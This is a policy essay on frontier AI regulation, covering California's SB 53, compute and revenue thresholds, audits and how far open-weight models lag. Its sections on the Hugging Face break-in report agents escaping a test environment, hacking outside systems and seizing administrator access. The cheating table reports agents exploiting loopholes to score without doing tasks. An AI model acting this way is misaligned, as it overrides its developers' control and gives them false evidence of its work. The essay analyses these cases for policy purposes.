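The true rate may now be higher. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, an independent evaluator, thinks most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate covers overall capability, not just efficiency, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If efficiency gains did come twice as fast, the compute needed for a given capability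 would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and California's threshold would be out of date by a factor of nearly ten after a year.

A single rate can also mislead, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. These gains go mainly to developers that already train large models. Capable models below the threshold are therefore likely to come from leading laboratories, as Anthropic's did, before they come from small ones.

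### Small models and long answers

A developer can also make a smaller model from a strong one. Besides distillation, Maldonado mentions quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, and pruning, which removes the weights that matter least.

Ball and Ramakrishnan report that OpenAI's small model o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1's release. Epoch AI thinks training o3-mini probably took less than 10^25 FLOP, which would put it below even the EU's threshold.

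Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The same model often does better with more time, so part of its capability comes from compute that the developer or customer uses after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU AI Act, the 2023 executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of their thresholds accounts for this compute. It suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might require only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer.

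Lawmakers can't fix this by adding the compute used to answer questions to the total. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters that reasons for a million tokens uses about 2 × 10^17 operations on a question. California's threshold is about 500 million times higher. The compute used to answer all customers' questions could be enormous for a popular model, but it would reflect the model's popularity more than its ability, and nobody would know it before release.

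Caputo warned in early 2025 that laws based on training compute might also fail because pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, seemed to be reaching its limits. That forecast has not held up so far. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, beside OpenAI's, and loss kept falling at both companies. Large training runs still improve models, but a smaller run is now weaker evidence that a model is less capable.

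Even a model's total training compute is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the compute used for synthetic training data and for runs that fail and restart, a question EU guidelines have since partly answered. They also raise two cases that are still difficult. A model that keeps learning while customers use it has no obvious end to its training. And if a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, a new model built on that design may fall below the threshold even though it owes its abilities to a model above it. METR's findings make the second case less hypothetical than it was in 2025.

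### Whether to raise the threshold or lower it

Those who think the threshold covers too much want to raise it over time, while Anthropic has proposed since June 2026 to lower it to 10^25 for large developers. They disagree partly because "frontier" can mean either the most advanced models at any given time or all models above some level of danger, as Toner and Fist point out.

A compute threshold must rise over time to track the largest training runs but fall to track a fixed capability, so one that stays at 10^26 FLOP gradually becomes wrong for both purposes. Suppose two thresholds start at that level. The one that tracks the largest runs, growing 4.6-fold a year as in Epoch AI's median scenario, reaches 2.1 × 10^27 after two years. The one that tracks a fixed capability, falling threefold a year, reaches 1.1 × 10^25, about 190 times lower.

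Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the danger. If the concern is that the newest models may do things nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise with the frontier, and last year's models can drop out once people understand them. If the concern is that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the danger remains when better models appear, and coverage has to include ever smaller training runs. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, which fits the second concern better. On that reading, Anthropic's proposal moves the threshold in the right direction, though if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the threshold would need another tenfold cut in about two years.

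A threshold for the most advanced models could also be relative, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. In Epoch AI's median scenario, about 11 notable models a year would fall in that range by 2030, which a regulator could manage. But the regulator would have to know how much compute the largest run used. One developer's huge, inefficient run would also raise the threshold for everyone and could exempt a more efficient rival with a better model.

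### What the revenue test adds

SB 53 requires developers to meet both the compute and revenue tests for its upper tier, so the revenue test can exclude developers but can't add one whose capable model the compute test missed. Bullock and colleagues show how much this choice matters in their history of SB 1047. The May 2024 version covered a model if it took more than 10^26 FLOP to train *or* could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model that took that much in 2024. The second condition guarded against covering too few models, because it would have adjusted automatically for efficiency gains. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped that condition and instead required more than 10^26 FLOP *and* a training cost above $100 million, which guarded against covering too many models.

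The start-ups that the revenue test keeps out of the upper tier have raised a great deal of money and sold little. Two founders with a free image generator are exempt from SB 53 whatever their revenue, because they can't afford the compute. A training run above 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million in 2024, according to Bullock and colleagues. A laboratory that raises $3 billion from investors, spends half of it on training and has no product yet would have only the lower tier's duties, though it could pay for a safety team more easily than many firms with $500 million in sales.

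Revenue is therefore a poor guide even to a developer's ability to comply, which is the main reason for using it. It will become a better guide as compute gets cheaper and small firms start to train models with more than 10^26 operations. Revenue is also practical to use because companies already calculate it and auditors check it. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue too, so a developer can't get under the threshold by moving revenue to an affiliate.

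The revenue test also makes a lower compute threshold easier to accept. If California lowered its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and kept the $500 million condition, the heavier duties would reach more models from rich companies and still none from start-ups. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, and Mistral Large 2 would both be above the new threshold, but Mistral's revenue would keep it in the lower tier.

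### Spending on AI research

Ball and Ramakrishnan would measure a company's spending instead of its revenue. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on relevant AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Work counts as relevant if it is meant to produce models that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at about a typical human level or above.

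A spending test would cover the laboratory with $3 billion and no product, and it would leave out a retailer or oil company that trains one large model as an experiment. This largely answers Bommasani and colleagues' objection to tests of company size. Regulators would also not have to define a "new model", which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones.

The duties could then extend to everything the company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that guards a powerful algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it. Another developer might have a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the two could be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous on its own.

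They acknowledge that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries, but reply that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related firms as one. Attempts would also be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier. They accept a more serious objection, that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers that spend far less. A company could reach the frontier on $300 million a year, or reach it first in one dangerous field. DeepSeek's success with limited resources is the usual example, and efficiency gains make similar cases more likely.

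The dollar figure would also go out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need fewer changes than a compute threshold because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. They are probably right about the companies, but in Epoch AI's median scenario, investment in the largest computing cluster grows about threefold a year, to $200 billion in 2030. By then, $1 billion a year might be an ordinary budget.

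### Capability, users and official judgement

Testing what models can do is the most direct way to find dangerous ones. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and update a definition based on capabilities. Bommasani and colleagues also find the approach promising, but they ask which tests are trustworthy enough to use in law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection is that if a dangerous result brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one, or not to write it down. The public still depends heavily on developers' own research to learn what these models can do, so a law that discouraged this research could leave everyone worse informed. Compulsory tests by outsiders would reduce the problem, but the law would then need some other way to decide whose models to test.

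Pretraining loss could serve as a general measure of capability that doesn't require tests for specific dangers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt voluntary limits based partly on it. Because loss measures the result of pretraining rather than the compute used, developers can't avoid the limit by training a strong model more efficiently. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in capability.

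User counts suit harms that grow as more people depend on a model, such as a fault that spreads through thousands of businesses. The EU already applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. But user counts are a poor guide to catastrophic risk. A homework helper may have 50 million users, while a laboratory can run its most dangerous model internally with no public users. Users can also be counted only after release, when an open model's weights may already have been widely copied.

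Official designation can take all these measures into account, and it can cover a model like o3-mini that falls below every numerical threshold. But officials have to know which developers to examine. Caputo argues that the EU's system tacitly depends on a small group of leading companies that the authorities already watch. If many more developers reach the frontier, the AI Office can't examine them all, and 10^25 becomes the threshold in practice, even though the Act also refers to capabilities. Designation is also harder for developers to predict than a numerical threshold. Bullock and colleagues note that uncertainty about coverage leads some companies to spend too much on compliance and others to break the law by accident.

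Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be used alone and works best as a simple first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look. A law could set the filter low, require every developer above it to test its models, and base the heavier duties on the results. Skipping the tests would then be a violation, so developers would have less reason to avoid finding out what their models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe another option, in which one model above the compute threshold brings all of a developer's risky activities under the law. That would cover o3-mini because OpenAI has trained larger models, but it would not cover an equally capable model from a company that had never trained a large one.

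## Whether the duties make the largest developers safer

The regulated hubs in the race simulations act safely because Cimpeanu and colleagues fixed their behaviour, which no law can do to a company. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, and each developer decides what goes into its framework. A company can comply with the law by following a weak framework, or it can break a strong one in the hope of not being caught.

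In the early-race payoffs, a hub with 20 safe neighbours earns 1,512 points by being unsafe and 1,020 by being safe. For safety to earn more, the expected penalty would have to exceed 492 points, about a third of the unsafe hub's income. If the hub publishes a framework and cuts corners anyway, its neighbours see the higher income and start cutting corners too. If they were all unsafe, the penalty would have to take 729 of the hub's 765 points. SB 53's largest fine, $1 million per violation, is 0.01% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. Points in a simulation don't convert into dollars, but a fine of that size is unlikely to change much by itself, so if disclosure makes large developers safer, most of the effect has to come from something other than fines.

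### How publishing a plan could change conduct

Once a large developer publishes its framework, the law requires the developer to follow it. This gives the developer a reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to promise less. Suppose one laboratory promises outside testers four weeks with every new model, and another promises them "appropriate" access. If both allow three weeks, only the first has clearly broken its promise.

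In February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing the model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). OpenAI denied it, and no public penalty appears to have followed. The law allowed critics to accuse OpenAI of a legal violation, but settling the accusation would have required a regulator with the evidence and the will to pursue it.

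Reputation could matter more than fines to a company that needs customers, investors and recruits. But companies that disclose problems can look worse than those that stay silent. In August 2026 Anthropic published its second Risk Report, 186 pages on the dangers of its own models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in an automated filter meant to catch chemical and biological misuse. A competitor with the same gap and no such report would have had no bad press. Some readers reward candour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi began as a sceptic of these reports but came to value them for revealing alarming facts that Anthropic didn't have to disclose, assuming the company wasn't leaving out the worst.

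SB 53 protects some employees who reveal what their company leaves out, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. The law mainly protects staff whose job is to manage safety risks. An engineer on another team who notices that a colleague skipped a test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, and much dangerous conduct in AI development is legal.

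Finally, better-informed officials can write better rules. They could learn from incident reports and summaries of internal risks which precautions fail and which developers need attention, even if no report changes anything at the company that files it. This route is the slowest, and it depends on companies reporting the right events.

### California's first year

Supporters of SB 53 defend it chiefly as a way to inform officials. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in ineffective policies if they act too early but leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose their reasoning, and government bodies have powers to check their claims. The approach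 comes from the California policy report by Bommasani and colleagues, who called it "trust but verify".

A year after the law passed, California had yet to build much of its system for verification. Singer and colleagues say the state needs to strengthen how it evaluates models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They treat some basic design choices as open, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

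Although the statute contains numerical thresholds for coverage, Singer and colleagues list which companies should be subject to such policies among the decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

Singer and colleagues still call the law a critical first step, and they wrote with unusual access to the people involved. Of the study's thirteen authors, one has since joined the state office that receives incident reports and another has joined Anthropic. That experience makes the study informative about the law's design, but it is weaker evidence on whether the duties have made companies safer. Showing that would require comparing what companies did with what they would have done without the law.

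Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, assesses SB 53 more harshly in a paper opposing its use as a federal standard. It mainly objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, so ARI expects action only in fairly egregious cases. The amendments on whistleblowers make this worse by weakening one of these three sources.

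ARI also objects that the law sets no minimum standard. A company could publish a framework saying that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. It can also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. ARI points out that SB 53 doesn't require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already on the market.

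A company must follow its framework, so if it promises there to withdraw a model that fails a certain test, it is legally required to do so. But the duty exists only because the company chose to make that promise. A developer with a careful framework therefore has stricter legal obligations than a careless developer, which is nearly the opposite of what a regulator would want.

ARI preferred the original version of New York's RAISE Act. But according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws that New York and Illinois enacted are, like California's, about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. ARI's objections therefore largely apply in all three states.

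### The break-in at Hugging Face

The worst known incident of 2026 happened at a leading developer. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

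The Attorney General alleges that similar incidents involved databases of widely used code, public information websites and a foreign government's health records. OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

These facts support putting duties on the largest developers. The agents were running on models more advanced than anything on sale, and few organisations have such models or the computing power to run hundreds of agents on one test. The danger also arose before release, so rules for finished products would not have covered it. However, investigators have examined OpenAI far more closely than most developers. Nobody has published a comparable count of lost control at smaller companies, so it may have happened there too.

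The incident also shows that a developer can be covered by a safety law and still be unsafe. OpenAI almost certainly counts as a large frontier developer under SB 53 because of its revenue and the size of its models. Yet Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, regards that as a mistake.

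The definition of a reportable incident helps to explain the gap. According to analysts for the California Assembly, the bill counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in compromised Hugging Face's security and damaged OpenAI's credibility, but there are no reports that it hurt anyone. The act also covers a model's use of deception to escape its developer's monitoring, provided this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in during a cybersecurity test fits that description poorly. The experimental models may also have fallen below the compute threshold of 10^26 training operations, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish suggested.

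The break-in is therefore better evidence of what the duties covered at the time than of how well they work. A rule that required developers to report every escape from a test environment might have alerted officials weeks earlier, since the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes. The attack also came about two weeks before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties.

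### Which laws California used against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the complaint cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public authorities act against public nuisances, traditionally such things as polluted water and blocked roads. It does not cite SB 53. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he considers dangerous.

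Neither law has a compute or revenue threshold. If the state wins, the case will show that the state can act against dangerous AI development without first deciding which developers are influential, and it could use the same legal theory against a start-up that runs a reckless test. But suits like this come after the damage, too late for an order about future conduct to prevent the attack. A duty to test the containment system beforehand might have prevented it.

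Bonta's central allegation is that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. A company that publishes more about its precautions gives a prosecutor more statements to compare with its conduct, even if the prosecutor never invokes SB 53. But the prosecutor needs internal records to make that comparison. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

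No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If he is right about the other laboratories, that strengthens the case for imposing duties on all the leading developers, but it also makes the incident less useful as evidence that OpenAI is worse than its rivals.

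### A true statement that told readers too little

Anthropic's August report shows how a company can disclose a great deal and still leave a misleading impression. It covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which matters for safety because a laboratory whose models improve each other may advance faster than its precautions. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate of just under two in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

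A reader told only that the factor is below two might guess 1.3. A year's worth of ordinary progress would take a little over nine months at that rate, compared with about six months at 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Because 1.97 is less than 2, SB 53's ban on materially false statements would probably not apply to such a sentence. The difference still mattered in practice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

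METR could find the discrepancy only because Anthropic gave it the private version and a large amount of other internal data. A developer that gives outside reviewers no access will never have a discrepancy of this kind on record, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic is less honest than its competitors.

### How often the models cheat

Outsiders can also test finished models without the developer's help. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks by using a loophole to reach a high score without doing the work. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one cheated. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives results from both the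 top and bottom of the ranking.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All four developers are among the largest in the field and are natural targets for concentrated duties, yet the highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, though all three come from one company with one set of legal duties. Whether the law covers the developer therefore doesn't explain these differences. SB 53 sets no maximum rate of cheating, so a developer can sell the worst model in the table without breaking the act.

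The test doesn't show that the duties are useless. Showing that would require comparing rates before and after the law, or between similar developers on either side of the threshold, and there are too few such developers for the second comparison to be reliable.

Low scores can mislead too. OpenAI has the best result in the table but had the most serious incident of the year. One likely reason is that Gray Swan tested products on the market, while the agents in the July incident ran on experimental models. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards during such experiments. An average can also hide a concentrated problem. A model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 averages 0.8%, the same as Astra.

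Cheating is also hard to detect. In a separate study, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in each model's reasoning and actions. AISI presents its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases, so rates from two different tests can't be ranked against each other.

A public comparison of models strengthens the pressure that reputation puts on developers to make them safer. According to InternetUA, most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, which makes rivals hard to compare. With Gray Swan's comparison, a company choosing an agent to handle its accounts can now see that one model cheats in about one run in 125 and another in more than half of runs. This pressure requires no duty on the developer, and it extends to any model that Gray Swan can obtain.

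### What outside auditors would add

The six companies in the White House accord are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor could check whether a company does what its framework promises, which would fill the gap that ARI identifies. Gray Swan can test a finished model, but it can't see whether a laboratory skipped a step in its own procedure or ignored an alarm during an experiment, because that requires reading internal records.

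How much the public learns depends on the auditor's terms. METR reviewed Anthropic several times in 2026, with different access and different rights to publish:

| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the August report on misalignment | the internal version of the report only | could veto the review or redact any part | no redactions |
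| Review of the August report on automated research | the private version and extensive internal data | could redact non-public information | risk low, but early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |
| Assessment of research speed-up | extensive internal data | could redact non-public information | conclusions published, most of the key evidence redacted |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes and did not alter its conclusions. But a right of veto weakens even a favourable review, because readers can't tell how many critical reviews the company may have suppressed. METR secured a better arrangement for the two November documents, under which it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. In the assessment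 of research speed-up, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, so the public got an independent judgement but had little means of checking it.

Outside review can also change what a company publishes. After reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) said it expected the company to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed. Correcting a document is a modest gain, but under a law based on disclosure, the document contains much of the information officials have.

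Auditors also need a standard that the company didn't write, such as the accounting rules that financial auditors use. The accord's minimum standards are due only after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first auditors may have little to apply except each company's own framework. They could then report whether a company follows its framework, but not whether the framework is adequate.

California is slowly moving in the same direction. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new state laws on auditing. SB 813 creates a class of government-approved auditors, with approval criteria due by 1 May 2027. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under this law is relevant to the developer's liability but doesn't decide it. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029 and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires developers to be audited. In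 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend options for compulsory verification, auditors based inside companies and emergency shutdown powers. On 18 November his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

If OpenAI's agents left traces of earlier escapes in the weeks before the Hugging Face incident, an independent auditor with access to the test logs might have found them and warned the company. OpenAI would still have decided whether to stop the tests, and under a voluntary accord a company can legally ignore such a warning.

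## Smaller, open-weight and foreign developers outside the duties

Even if every covered developer became perfectly safe, the law would not make the uncovered ones any safer. Governor Gavin Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law. He wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a bill aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous than the models ...".

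Newsom also thought the bill too strict on large models, because it applied the same standards even to their most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the models in high-risk settings. He named no dangerous small model in his message. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which also puts its main duties on the largest developers.

A small model could be dangerous because it has a special skill that bigger models lack, such as designing biological sequences. An uncovered developer's general-purpose model could also be dangerous if it catches up with what the leaders' models could do some months earlier, and people whom the leaders would have refused can use it. There is much more evidence about catching up, because many uncovered models are open-weight and anyone can test them.

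### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by counting the days since a closed model first matched its score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

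The 64-day figure is the more useful of Kimi's two for anyone preparing defences, because it measures the time between the first public model at that level and the first one that anyone could copy. It is a minimum, since Kimi was also the first open model to reach some lower scores, which closed models had reached even earlier.

Other estimates use other tests. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the average gap since January on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the index limited to cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the British institute's own hacking tests, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares how long a task open and closed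 models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several further estimates.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general ability | about 3 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | length of task | 4.4 months |
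| Epoch AI, September 2026 | reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | general ability | 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, 93 days a month later |

The gap isn't clearly closing. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking ability fell from its earlier figure of 6 to 10 months, which covered open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

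The difference in ability between open and closed models can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. On Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long.

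### Why the benchmarks may be wrong

Open models may be further behind than most of these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, deliberately or not, which raises a model's score more than its ability.

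Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own jobs supports the same conclusion. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). No model reliably met their standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but the open-weight models struggled even with those.

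Long tasks seem to widen the gap. AISI found GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, four months behind on short exercises that each test one hacking skill, and almost seven months behind in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Small weaknesses add up over that many steps. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would complete all 32 in 19% of its attempts, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would do so in 3%. However, AISI has fewer simulated networks than short exercises, and treats their results as weaker evidence.

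Old tests can hide the gap between models. The research firm SemiAnalysis scored models from each era by setting the era's best result on each test to 100. DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. When both models are that close to the top, the tests have little room left to show how far newer models have moved ahead.

For a criminal, however, the gap between open and closed models may be smaller than benchmarks show. The developer of a closed model can refuse a hacker's requests or close the account, so the hacker may get much less than the model's full ability. An open model's user can remove its safety controls, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out. AISI had little need to do so with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after being asked again a few times.

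### The case that cheap models will catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models built on small budgets will approach the best ones in quality, even if the leading companies go on outspending everyone. They measure quality by pretraining loss, which they estimate with an established scaling law:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the effective compute used in training, and 1.7 is the minimum loss, however much compute is used. Each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30% of the loss above that minimum, so the richest developers soon pay enormous sums for small improvements.

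Suppose a small developer spends $1,000 on training every year. Better chips and better algorithms multiply what the money buys by about 3.9 a year. A rich developer starts with the same budget, benefits from the same progress, and also increases its spending 3.6-fold every year. The formula then gives:

| Year | Rich developer's compute, as a multiple of the small one's | Small developer's loss | Rich developer's loss | Gap |
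|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The rich developer's advantage peaks after a little over three years. By year 10, the developer uses 340,000 times as much compute but has less than half its peak advantage. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on total compute may not prevent frontier abilities from becoming widely available. Regulators would have to monitor many more systems or find other targets, such as data and algorithms.

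The same formula also supports the other side. The small developer matches the rich one's year-5 and year-10 models only in about years 9.7 and 19. The delay therefore grows from about 4.7 years to about 9, even though the gap in quality shrinks. If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, the delay matters more than the gap.

The leading open-weight developers trail the frontier by only months because they aren't small. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by improving Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Amazon is one of the world's largest companies. When such developers fall outside the duties, it is because of where they operate or how a threshold measures them.

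Gundlach and colleagues' formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. They are unsure that it holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on data they generate themselves, methods that now matter a great deal. They also acknowledge that a tiny advantage can decide a contest, as it does in a running race, and hacking is a contest of this kind. In their data on actual models, quality is converging quickly among models that cost about the same to run, but the gap to the best looks constant or even growing among models of similar size.

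### Who uses open models, and for what

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has given the clearest official account of misuse. CyberScoop reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that the centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they weren't novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those the centre had seen.

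This supports only part of Newsom's objection. Cheap models outside the duties evidently help attackers. But the developer of a closed model can detect and cut off resold access, so duties on the largest developers could address some of these attacks. It isn't clear how much of the rise came from open-weight models.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, several commentators warned of disaster if criminals ever got hold of a model that good at hacking. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing in early October that events had proved them wrong. In his judgement, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had reached that level, and little had happened in the month or more since its weights became public. A wave of critical vulnerabilities was then disclosed in widely used software such as GitLab, which people called "Black October". By the end of the month Lambert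 largely stood by his view, but nervously, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word. He now expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software, while public infrastructure keeps running.

October is a poor test of either view. The open model GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview, so open models may not quite have reached the level the warnings were about. A vulnerability can also be disclosed without being used in an attack. The people who find it may be repairing it, and they may have used a closed model.

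In November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies large and small were adopting Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Price explains much of the appeal. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run on Claude Opus 4.5, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that replacing the models later would take years. Adoption isn't a harm in itself, but its spread among American firms is a reason to care about flaws in these models.

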